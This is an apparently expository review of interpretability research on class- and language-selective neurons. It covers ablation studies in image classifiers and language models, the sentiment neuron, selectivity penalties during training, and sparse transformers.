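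I don't think this shows that a network would be better without its selective units. When Kanda and colleagues removed many units at once, networks that kept a mixture of selective and unselective units did better than those that kept only one kind. Removing many units also increased the loss by more than 1,000 per cent. Multiplying the median increase from removing a single unit by the 4,096 units in AlexNet's fc6 gives only about 217 per cent, so removing units one at a time greatly underestimates their combined effect.

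The results may also not hold for difficult photographs, because Kanda and colleagues used only the five photographs of each class that the networks recognised best. With only five per class, a few stray activations can raise a unit's selectivity index considerably.

The negative correlation may arise simply because selective units tend to be active for few photographs. Zeroing a unit has no effect on a photograph for which it already outputs zero, so removing a rarely active unit can change few answers, whether or not the photographs that activate it belong to one class. Sparseness, which is measured without the labels, predicted low damage even better than selectivity did, with a correlation of −0.51 in AlexNet's fc6. Comparing selective and unselective units that are active equally often could separate the two explanations.

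### Which class suffers

Someone who calls a unit a bus detector usually expects its removal to harm the recognition of buses more than that of any other class. The correlation that Zhou and colleagues reported does not test this, because they paired each unit's highest selectivity for any class with the largest drop in accuracy on any class after its removal, even if the two classes differed. A unit selective for buses would count in favour of their conclusion even if removing it harmed only the recognition of boats.

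They also tested the match by training a simple classifier to predict a unit's worst-hit class from its selectivity for every class, using three networks for training and two for testing. The classifier was right for 38 per cent of units. That is far better than picking one of 365 classes at random, but they did not report the accuracy of always guessing the most common worst-hit class.

Martin included that baseline in a similar test on a much smaller network, with 704 units and an accuracy of 76 per cent on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Always guessing the most common class was right 48 per cent of the time, while classifiers trained on three different selectivity scores were right 23 to 32 per cent of the time. In a direct comparison, the class for which a unit was most selective was also the class hurt most by removing it for 19 per cent of units by the class selectivity index or maximum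 informedness, and for 16 per cent by precision. Random guessing would give about 10 per cent.

These percentages are low partly because removing many of the units had little effect. Of the 704 units, 512 were in the fully connected layer, where removing a unit reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class by only about 1 per cent on average. With drops this small, which class was worst hit could depend on a handful of photographs. Units whose removal clearly reduces accuracy on one class are more informative.

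Martin found 36 such units, about 5 per cent of the total (the thesis misprints this as 0.05 per cent). When any one of them was removed, the worst-hit class lost more than 5 per cent of its correctly recognised photographs and accounted for more than half of the losses. The class for which a unit was most selective was also the worst-hit class for 15 units by maximum informedness, 13 by the class selectivity index and 9 by precision. This agreement of 25 to 42 per cent was higher than in the whole network, but under every measure the two classes still differed for most of the 36 units.

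The 36 units also had an average class selectivity index of only 0.15, compared with 0.44 for the whole network. Martin takes this to show that specialised units have low selectivity. But the overall figure mostly reflects the fully connected layer, which averaged 0.55, while the four convolutional layers averaged between 0.09 and 0.20. The specialised units illustrated in the thesis are all convolutional. If most of the others are too, their selectivity is typical for their layers, and Martin has made the mistake that Amjad and colleagues warned against.

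Individual units show how far selectivity and damage can diverge:

- Removing one unit in the second convolutional layer cost the network 77 per cent of the deer it had recognised, although all three scores labelled it a horse unit. It also reduced overall accuracy by 15 per cent, so it was useful for much more than deer.
- The unit with the highest informedness, 0.72 for cars, had no significant effect when removed.
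- A unit with a perfect class selectivity index of 1 was active for only one photograph, and its removal had no significant effect on any class.
- The unit with the highest precision, 0.97 for cars, behaved as its label suggests. Its removal reduced accuracy on cars by 15 per cent and overall accuracy by only 2 per cent.

In this network, the units with the largest class drops were usually general-purpose, and the correlation between largest class drop and overall drop was 0.89. This is partly because each class makes up a tenth of the test set instead of 1/365, so damage to one class lowers overall accuracy much more. The network also has many more units per class than AlexNet trained on Places, which may reduce the need for specialized units.

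Martin also noticed that the photographs a network misclassified after losing a unit were often not the ones that had activated the unit most. The margin formula allows this because a photograph of a bus that strongly activates the unit may have a large enough margin to be classified correctly without it, while one that activates the unit weakly may have a margin so small that removing the unit causes an error.

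An older experiment found a better match between what units were selective for and what removing them damaged. As Martin describes it, Bowers and colleagues (2016) trained a network to remember lists of words and removed 33 units that were highly selective for a letter. Accuracy fell by at most 2 per cent on words without the letter and by 25 per cent on average on words with it. But selectivity did not predict the size of the harm, since removing two of the units made the network fail on every word with the letter, and removing eight had no effect.

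### Which claims can stand together

The signs of the correlations can easily mislead anyone comparing these studies, because −0.43 and 0.43 in the table below mean the same thing.

| Study | Correlation with selectivity | How damage is expressed | More selective units tend to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | −0.428 | Rise in overall loss | Less damage |
| Kanda and colleagues, AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | Rise in overall loss | Less damage |
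| Martin, CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | Change in overall accuracy, with a drop negative | Less damage |
| Barrett and colleagues | about −0.22 | Change in accuracy on the worst-hit class, with a drop negative | More damage |

The main findings of Morcos and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are compatible. A unit's selectivity can be a poor guide to how much overall damage its removal causes, as Zhou and colleagues confirmed in their own networks, even if some selective units are essential for one or two classes. The suggestion that selective units are harmful also fits with their usefulness if it means only that a unit can help its own class while slightly hindering others. The stronger claim that a network should have no selective units conflicts with the results of Kanda and colleagues.

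Zhou and colleagues say that a unit's selectivity is a good predictor of how much removing it reduces accuracy on a single class. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom worked on the original study, disagree. They report a correlation of about −0.22 and call it relatively weak, since many highly selective units were unimportant even for individual classes. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ranks, so I think "weak" is the better description.

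They also disagree about whether studying selective units is a good way to understand a network. The bed and waterfall units show that it can be, because removing them harmed the classes one would expect. But Martin's results show that one cannot assume this for a unit nobody has removed. Anyone who claims that a network uses a unit to recognise buses should remove it and report the change for every class, along with the effect of removing other units from the same layer.

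Leavitt and Morcos point out that removing units from a trained network cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units in the first place, so they discouraged selectivity during training instead.

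## Removing selective neurons from language models

Two of the best-known claims about selective neurons concern language models. One is that a single neuron in a model of product reviews tracks whether a review is positive or negative. The other is that a model's ability in a language such as French depends on a small group of neurons specific to that language. In both cases, researchers later removed or altered the neurons to test how much the model depended on them.

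### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon reviews. Training used no sentiment labels. The researchers then ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the units' values at the end of each review, and trained a linear classifier on these values with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of its weights to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself.

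A threshold on a single unit in Radford and colleagues' language model classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews correctly 92.30 per cent of the time, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They inferred that this unit holds almost everything the model retains about sentiment.

They also fixed the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. With the unit at 1, the model wrote a review praising a hammock, and at −1 it wrote one complaining about a waste of money. The negative reviews sometimes included positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones. These samples are good evidence that the unit can influence the text, but the paper prints only a few, with no success rate or comparison with fixing other units. It also doesn't test whether the model needs the unit.

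Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent on four sets of reviews.

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
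| Amazon | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

The largest drop in accuracy was 0.66 points, and accuracy rose slightly on the first dataset. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a thousand classifiers for that dataset, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of them outperformed the sentiment neuron alone. A hundred inputs have an obvious advantage over one, but the result shows that other units also carry plenty of information about sentiment.

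### How a good readout can be dispensable

Suppose a hundred units each output 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 7. Each unit alone is right only about 56 per cent of the time. The sentiment neuron outputs their average, which reduces the noise to 0.7, so it is right about 92 per cent of the time. This makes it by far the best single readout. But if we delete it and retrain the classifier, the classifier can average the hundred units itself and reach the same 92 per cent.

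The language model might still depend on the sentiment neuron. If the part of the model that chooses the next character gets sentiment only from this neuron, removing it would stop sentiment from influencing the text, even though the hundred other units still carry it. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from a classifier's inputs, not from the model while it was writing, so their result is compatible with the effect Radford and colleagues saw. A more direct test would fix the neuron at its average, measure how much worse the model predicts reviews, and compare this with the effect of fixing other units that vary as much.

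### Removing grammar neurons from translation models

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) removed neurons from the model itself. They studied recurrent networks that translated between English and French or from German to English, and ranked the neurons in two ways. The first was to train a linear classifier to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech, and rank neurons by the size of the weights the classifier gave them. Some neurons looked very specialised. For one of them, nine of the ten words that activated it most were names of months, and the tenth was "presidential".

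The second ranking ordered neurons, without regard to grammar, by their highest correlation with any neuron in a separately trained model, much as the later search for Rosetta neurons did. Setting the top 50 neurons (2.5 per cent of the total) to zero lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of overlap with human translations. Zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by only half a point.

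Removing neurons in order of their importance for grammar damaged translation less than removing them in order of recurrence, but more than starting from the bottom of the recurrence ranking. The neurons that best revealed a word's grammar were therefore not the ones translation depended on most. Random neurons would have been a fairer control than the lowest-ranked ones, which may do very little.

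The same study shows that retraining a classifier can hide much of the effect of removing neurons. A classifier using all the neurons of an English translation model identified parts of speech with 93.5 per cent accuracy. When Dalvi and colleagues kept only the lowest-ranked 10 per cent of neurons and zeroed the rest, accuracy fell to 15.8 per cent. When they trained a new classifier on those same neurons, it reached 80.6 per cent. The remaining neurons still carried much of the information, but the original classifier had not learned to extract it from them.

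### Choosing neurons by language

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues applied their entropy score, LAPE, to several models and seven languages: English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. In the largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron in the lowest 1 per cent also had to be active for more than 51.5 per cent of tokens in some language. Four invented neurons show how the rule works, if we assume that only entropies below 1.5 bits fall in the lowest 1 per cent:

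| Activation rates | Entropy (bits) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 60% in Chinese, 1% in each other language | 0.67 | Chinese neuron |
| 60% in Chinese and in Japanese, 1% in each other language | 1.30 | Counts for both Chinese and Japanese |
| 4% in Chinese, 0% elsewhere | 0 | Rejected, because it is active too rarely |
| 60% in every language | 2.81 | Rejected, because its entropy is too high |

In LLaMA-2 70B, the rule selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Each language had between 4,980 and 6,154, except English, which had only 836. Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero at a time and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to open-ended questions from 1 to 10. Without the Chinese neurons, the average rating for answers to Chinese questions fell from 4.30 to 2.46, compared with 4.18 after they switched off random neurons. Without the French neurons, the rating for French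 fell from 4.19 to 2.50, but the rating for Spanish also fell, from 3.51 to 2.29. Neurons selected for one language can therefore also affect answers in another, at least when the languages are related.

After its Simplified Chinese neurons were removed, the model was asked in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the top of Everest. It still described the climber's excitement, but in a mix of Traditional characters and English. This suggests that the model could process the question without these neurons but needed them to write the answer consistently in Simplified Chinese.

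The random neurons in this experiment may have been too weak a comparison. The selected neurons were concentrated near the two ends of the network, with about 7,000 in the second layer but only about 100 in each of layers 5 to 47. If the researchers drew the random neurons evenly from all 80 layers, more than half came from these middle layers, where removing neurons may matter less. The selected neurons also had to be active for over half of the tokens in some language. In a later Llama model, a typical neuron is active for only about a quarter of tokens, and its activation is already close to zero when it is inactive. Zeroing a random neuron therefore tends to change less than zeroing a selected one, regardless of what either neuron does.

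The layers that need to be matched also differ between models. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) found that in models trained to follow instructions, language-selective neurons are mainly in the final layers rather than at both ends of the network.

### Controls matched by layer and by size of change

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full distribution of a neuron's activations in each language, including negative values, and selects neurons for which one language, the target, overlaps little with the rest. In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 2,972 neurons across seven languages. When the researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, the loss rose by an average of 1.198 on the target language and 0.006 on the others.

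The control neurons came from outside the selected groups but matched them in number in each layer, and each was shifted by as many standard deviations as its selected counterpart. This raised the loss by only 0.013, both on the target language and on the others. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, shifting the selected neurons multiplied perplexity by about 3.3, while shifting the controls multiplied it by about 1.01. Neither the choice of layers nor the size of the shifts can explain this difference.

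The study also found that the entropy rule selects many neurons that have little effect along with those that matter. Of the 4,587 neurons it selected in this model, the new method also selected 989. Altering those 989 raised the loss on the target language by 0.265, while altering the other 3,598 raised it by 0.103 and did more harm to other languages. For English, the entropy rule selected 61 neurons, and altering them did no measurable damage. Altering the new method's English neurons raised the loss on English by 1.47. Between 63 and 72 per cent of these neurons had a negative average activation on English text, so a rule that counts only positive activations could not have found them.

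The damage to understanding was smaller. On Belebele, a reading test with four options per question, the model averaged 47.0 per cent accuracy. Altering a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by 4.94 points with the new method and 2.75 with the entropy rule. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, the drops were 9.44 and 6.96 points. A threefold rise in perplexity accompanied a loss of about a fifth of the model's margin over guessing on the reading test.

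Other neurons may matter more for comprehension. *CRANE* (2026) selected neurons in Llama-2-7B by their estimated causal relevance instead of how often they were active. Switching off the neurons selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on Vietnamese Belebele from 37.2 to 22.3 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Switching off the same number of neurons chosen by the entropy rule caused only small changes, spread fairly evenly across the languages.

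### Amplifying and fine-tuning language neurons

If removing a language's neurons impairs a model's use of that language, strengthening them might improve it. LLaMA-2 often answered questions in the wrong language, so Tang and colleagues raised the neurons' activations to their average for the language of the question. The share of Indonesian questions answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 per cent. The quality of the answers changed much less, rising from 4.16 to 4.28 for Indonesian and falling slightly for Vietnamese.

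In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025), Mondal, Sen and colleagues tested whether such changes improve task performance. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on a task in English and tested them in other languages. One task, XNLI, is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The other, XQuAD, is to find the answer to a question in a passage. In Llama, the entropy rule selected between 145 and about 1,400 neurons for each of the original seven languages.

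Setting these neurons to their average for the target language hardly changed Llama's accuracy on XNLI, which went from 80.5 to 79.5 per cent in Vietnamese and from 70.0 to 70.4 per cent in Urdu. On XQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers in Chinese fell from 56 to 10 per cent. Selecting neurons by a different rule raised it to 61 per cent instead, but neither rule gave consistent gains across languages and models.

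Fine-tuning only the selected neurons did not help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. But this comparison was not very sensitive, because Mondal and colleagues also trained the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and the final classifier in every condition. Nearly all the learning may have happened in those parts.

They also concluded that zeroing the neurons makes the model worse at predicting text but does little harm to its performance on tasks. Their results support this for XNLI, where Vietnamese accuracy fell only from 80.5 to 79.8 per cent, but not for XQuAD. Zeroing the neurons chosen by the entropy rule cut exact answers in Chinese from 56 to 33 per cent in Llama and from 47 to 14 per cent in Mistral Nemo. XNLI requires only a choice between three labels, whereas XQuAD requires a phrase in the target language, so neurons that help the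 model write in that language may matter more for XQuAD. They reported results for random neurons only in the fine-tuning experiments, so it is unclear how much of the damage on XQuAD is specific to the language neurons.

Fine-tuning selected neurons has worked better elsewhere. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Gurgurov and colleagues in which it outperformed fine-tuning random neurons. Such a comparison has to match the random neurons to each selected group separately, because the selected groups can differ in size. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* selected over 0.7 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's parameters to fine-tune for Welsh but under 0.3 per cent for Georgian.

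### Neurons that control a decision

Zhao and colleagues studied models that classify speakers as cognitively healthy or impaired from recordings of them describing a picture. They compared recordings that a model had classified correctly and confidently, and selected the 0.5 per cent of neurons whose activation rates differed most between healthy and impaired speakers. Five models were accurate enough for this, which gave 24 groups of neurons.

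The researchers compared zeroing each group of neurons with zeroing 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Seven of the 24 groups had a significantly larger effect in the expected direction. In one model, Kimi-Audio, zeroing the neurons that were more active for healthy speakers changed 88 per cent of its correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16 per cent for random sets. The researchers also compared the eight groups with the largest effects against 20 sets of neurons that were active about as often and as strongly. Six of the eight still had a significantly larger effect, so high activity alone does not explain the result.

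The number of random sets matters when the gap in damage is smaller. If researchers only count how many random sets do at least as much damage as the selected group, that group could do more damage than all three of its controls by chance one time in four. The chance is one in six with five random sets, as in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026), and one in 21 with twenty.

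Removing the neurons mostly pushed the model towards the same answer for every recording, but largely preserved their order from most to least likely to show impairment. For the four groups with the strongest effects, adding the same constant to the model's preference on every recording accounts for 61 to 91 per cent of the change. A neuron group can therefore change most of a model's answers without holding most of the information those answers depend on.

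Information about the diagnosis was spread widely across the neurons. A classifier trained on the selected neurons distinguished healthy from impaired speakers with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0.67 to 0.84 for the models' own answers. But classifiers trained on random sets of the same size, or on all the neurons, did about as well, so predictive performance alone would not have singled out the selected neurons.

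### What a group can show that one neuron cannot

Removing a group of neurons can reveal a function that removing one neuron would miss, since other neurons may compensate for a single loss, as they did in the image classifiers. Researchers can also compare the effects of removing groups with different functions. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 46 tasks, selecting the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the largest estimated effect on each task. Removing neurons for language tasks caused grammatical errors but largely preserved reasoning. Removing neurons for physical reasoning lowered accuracy on that kind of task by 16 per cent, and the models reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. If one group were simply more important in general, removing it should have harmed both abilities more than removing the other group did. However,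 the neurons were selective in their estimated effects, and this does not show that selective activity would have identified them.

Removing a group of neurons measures their combined effect, but individual neurons may contribute very unequally. If removing 1,000 neurons raises the loss by 1, each neuron might contribute 0.001, ten neurons might contribute 0.1 each and the rest nothing, or the neurons might be copies of each other, so that the loss rises only when nearly all are gone. Removing random halves of the group can help distinguish these cases. In the first case, removing any half raises the loss by 0.5. In the second, the increase depends on how many of the ten important neurons the half contains, and is typically between about 0.34 and 0.66. In the third, removing either half barely changes the loss.

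A model may also implement a function through a direction that no list of neurons captures well. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found a direction in a Qwen model that separates English from Chinese. Adding it in one layer during an English-to-Chinese test made 99.4 per cent of the output's characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random direction of the same length. Removing the direction in a late layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89 to 18 per cent, while removing it in early or middle layers changed little. The drop might only show that the model falls back on English when something disturbs its choice of language, so the researchers did not conclude that the model needs this one direction to represent which language it is using.

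## Raising or lowering selectivity during training

In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers the selectivity of all hidden units together, and measured the effect on accuracy.

### A penalty on selectivity

Their loss is

loss = cross-entropy − α × mean selectivity

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier, is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. Mean selectivity is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. It excludes the output layer, whose units have to be selective. Training can raise or lower the index directly because it changes smoothly with the network's weights.

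The sign of α determines whether training raises or lowers selectivity. If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training lowers selectivity. At α = −1, for example, reducing mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 lowers the selectivity term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as cross-entropy rises by less than that. If α is positive, training raises selectivity, and if α is zero, the loss is cross-entropy alone.

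The main experiment used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained twenty networks for each value of α. With ordinary training, mean selectivity was 0.35 and accuracy was 51.57 per cent. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60 per cent. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. Penalties stronger than α = −3.5 reduced accuracy by increasing amounts.

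These averages mean that the typical unit was not very selective to begin with. A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its best class as to the others on average. The ratio is about 1.6 at an index of 0.22 and about 1.3 at 0.12.

Lowering selectivity did not improve the accuracy of two networks trained on CIFAR-10, but both tolerated large reductions with little loss. ResNet20 lost no accuracy when selectivity was cut 2.5-fold, and about 2 percentage points when it was cut about twentyfold. After the larger cut, its mean selectivity index was about 0.01, so a typical unit responded only about 2 per cent more strongly to its best class than to the others. A version of VGG16 lost about half a percentage point after a fivefold cut and one point after a tenfold cut.

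Raising selectivity was harmful in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly even at the smallest positive α, and fell to about 25 per cent at α = 5. At α = 0.7, when accuracy had already fallen, most units in ResNet18 and ResNet20 were still active for at least 80 per cent of pictures. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the drop, that the networks raised their index with units that are active for hardly any pictures.

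A more likely reason is that early units have to respond to many classes. The first layers of ResNet18 have 64 feature maps each, so if each map responded to only one class, at least 136 of the 200 classes would have no map.

### Checking whether the selectivity only moved

A network could satisfy the penalty and still distinguish the classes by moving the distinction from single units to combinations of units. Suppose one unit outputs 6 for buses and 4 for boats, and another outputs 4 for buses and 6 for boats. Each has an index of 0.2. But a unit in the next layer that subtracts the second output from the first, and replaces negative results with zero, outputs 2 for buses and 0 for boats, so its index is 1.

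Leavitt and Morcos checked for this in two ways. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks' layers by looking for weighted sums of units in one that match weighted sums in the other. It gives a distance of zero if one layer's activity is a rotation of the other's. They measured the distances between pairs of low-selectivity networks that differed only in their random starting points, and between low-selectivity and ordinary networks. If the penalty had only rotated the activity, the two sets of distances should have been similar. The distances to ordinary networks were significantly larger at every α in ResNet20, and at every α except −0.1 in ResNet18.

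This shows that the penalty did more than rotate the activity, but it doesn't show what else the penalty did. The baseline also came only from low-selectivity networks. If ordinary networks vary more among themselves than low-selectivity networks do, that would also make the distances to them larger.

As a second check, Leavitt and Morcos tested directly whether the missing selectivity was present in combinations of units. For each layer, they searched for the rotation that gave the highest mean index, then measured the index along the rotated axes on new pictures. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units. However, the maximum was always higher than the selectivity of single units, and in the last two convolutional layers it hardly changed with α. The output layer has to compute the class from weighted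 sums of the units just before it, so class-selective directions probably have to remain there.

Even where the maximum fell, the classes may have remained easy to separate. In the four-unit layer from an earlier section, the cat direction had an index of only 0.43 but separated cats from everything else perfectly. The penalty also applies only to a feature map's average over all positions. A map could have the same average for buses and boats but be active at different positions for each, and later layers could use that difference.

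### What this implies about ordinary networks

Leavitt and Morcos conclude that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. The claim that it isn't necessary is well supported for image classifiers of this kind. But an ordinary network may still depend on the selective units it has. Suppose one network recognises buses with a single bus detector, and another uses the difference between the two units above. Both work, so the detector isn't necessary in general, but removing it from the first network would still stop that network from recognising buses.

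Ordinary classifiers do use some selective units, such as the bed and waterfall units in the ablation experiments. Ordinary language models also rely on single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement. In another task, the model had to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled individual steps, such as the one from city to state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

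The penalty also acts on selectivity for classes, which differs from selectivity for features. If a tenth of the pictures in every class contain stripes, a unit that responds to all the striped pictures and no others is a perfect stripe detector, but its class selectivity index is 0, so the penalty does not suppress it. If 20 of 200 classes have wheels, a wheel detector that responds equally to those 20 classes and to no others has an index of 0.83, and the penalty would lower that index. A network with low class selectivity may therefore have lost its wheel detectors and still have many units that each respond to one clear feature.

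### Noise and deliberate attacks

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness*, tested the same kinds of network on damaged pictures instead of clean ones. Some had ordinary corruptions, such as noise or blur. Others were adversarial, meaning an algorithm had changed the pixels slightly to increase the network's loss as much as possible.

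Lowering selectivity made networks more robust to corrupted pictures but less robust to attacks. The fuller version of the study, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), reports that ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted pictures rose from 13.5 per cent with ordinary training to 17 per cent at α = −2, with gains on all fifteen types of corruption. Better accuracy on clean pictures explains little of this gain, since it improved by at most about 2 points from a much higher base. Networks with higher selectivity kept more of their accuracy as attacks grew stronger.

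A made-up example shows how both can be true. One network distinguishes buses from boats with a single unit that outputs 10 for buses and 0 for boats. Another adds up a hundred units, each of which outputs 2 for buses and 0 for boats, and multiplies the total by 0.05. Both networks end up with 10 for buses and 0 for boats and use a threshold of 5.

Suppose noise shifts every unit by about 4, up or down at random. The first network's total moves by about 4, which is close to causing an error. The second network's total moves by only about 2, because most of the shifts cancel. But an attack can push all hundred units in the same direction. The second network's total then moves by 20, far past the threshold, while the first network's still moves by only 4.

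Leavitt and Morcos's measurements broadly fit this picture. In networks with low selectivity, a small change to the input produced a larger change in the output, and units varied less in sensitivity. The changes in activity also spanned more dimensions, especially in early layers and under adversarial attack.

They also tested whether robustness affects selectivity. AugMix, a training method that makes networks more robust to corruptions, lowered selectivity by about as much as a weak penalty (α between −0.1 and −0.2). Training on adversarial images raised selectivity, and stronger attacks during training raised it more. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other. The effect of selectivity on robustness is better supported, because the penalty targets selectivity directly. A training method such as AugMix changes many things in a network, so it could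 lower selectivity for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### The first epoch of training

To investigate why classifiers develop class selectivity when they can do without so much of it, Ranadive and colleagues tracked selectivity in ResNet-50 as it trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network within the first epoch. Over the next few epochs, it fell to a lower level in the early and middle parts of the network and settled there, but it stayed high in the last part.

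In most of the early and middle parts of the network, removing the selective units also did more damage in the first epochs than later, although removing random units did even more damage.

Ranadive and colleagues then applied a very strong penalty, α = −20, to only the early and middle layers. When the penalty started at the beginning of training, the network learned much less well and never caught up while the penalty lasted. When it started after one to five epochs, the final accuracy was almost normal. They conclude that selective units in these layers are crucial in the first epoch and mostly a leftover after that. Increasing selectivity in the early epochs did not help.

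They suggest that the network starts out using a shortcut. Activity in its early layers at first closely resembles activity in the later ones, so the later layers may be able to pass on crude class signals from the early ones. As training continues, the layers become less alike and the network no longer needs the shortcut. The similarity measurements are consistent with this explanation, but don't show that the selective units cause the later success.

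Another possible explanation is the size of the penalty. A network that guesses among a thousand classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9. At α = −20, a mean selectivity of 0.35 adds 7 to the loss, so early training could mostly reduce selectivity and teach the network little about pictures. An equally large penalty on some unrelated property might be just as disruptive. With α = −1, starting the penalty at the beginning of training made little difference, which agrees with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that a mild penalty is harmless.

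Batch size may matter too. Ranadive and colleagues trained on batches of 256 pictures, which would contain only about 226 of the thousand classes, mostly with one picture each. If they calculated the penalty from single batches, as Leavitt and Morcos did, it would mainly have penalized units for responding more strongly to one picture than to the rest.

The damage was also reversible. When the researchers applied the penalty for the first four epochs and then removed it, the network had caught up by about epoch 20. Early selectivity therefore seems to speed up learning, or at least suppressing it seems to slow learning, but a network can succeed without it.

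### Making neurons specialise

Selective units came at the expense of performance in Leavitt and Morcos's study, but a more recent language model shows that this depends a lot on the kind of selectivity sought and the number of neurons available. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4. For each token, each of the model's five layers keeps the activations of its eight most active neurons out of 8,192 and sets the rest to zero.

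This rule limits how many neurons are active at once, but leaves training to determine which classes or concepts, if any, each one responds to. To see whether the neurons had become easier to interpret, Korznikov and colleagues scored GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 100 randomly chosen neurons on twenty new passages each, where guessing would be right half the time. They did the same for dense models, which have no such limit.

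| Model | Neurons per layer | Description score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

Increasing width alone raised the score from 0.565 to 0.667. Limiting the number of active neurons raised it further to 0.866, a difference well outside the margin of error. As with other scores of this kind, the descriptions might still fail on near misses despite a high score.

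The model also relies on these neurons. Given a story about a hungry boy called Jack who goes looking for something, it predicts the word "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons alone gave 95 per cent of that probability. Removing them cut the probability to a fifth, while removing eleven random neurons barely changed it. One of the eleven responds to hunger, and forcing its activation strongly negative made "eat" much less likely. For fourteen of fifteen other prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reach the same 95 per cent, and the median was 12.

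#### What the design costs

The Sparse Transformer needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with equal loss. Only eight neurons contribute to each layer's output, which saves some computation, but the model has to calculate all 8,192 activations to find those eight. Even if the software skips every zero, these layers require about four times as many multiplications as those in the dense model.

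At equal width, the cost appears as a higher loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256 and K is the number allowed to be active. Reducing K from 64 to 8 at the same width raises the loss by about 3 per cent. Making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels this. The widest models also wasted neurons, since with 16,384 per layer and a limit of eight, 23 per cent were almost never active. In the main model this was 3.5 per cent.

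Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some blocks of neurons for each token, can become much wider without a matching rise in computation. A similar approach may make larger Sparse Transformers practical, but they haven't demonstrated this. Mixture-of-experts models save computation by skipping whole blocks, whereas the Sparse Transformer has to compare every neuron. Korznikov and colleagues also note that neurons in mixture-of-experts models are still polysemantic. Their Sparse Transformer is tiny, and its neurons mostly capture word patterns and simple story events.

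A further experiment shows why the extra neurons matter. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had eight times as many. The mixing came back in the smaller layer. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for most of each dense neuron's activity, and one dense neuron combined four unrelated sparse neurons, including one for body parts and one for expressions of time.

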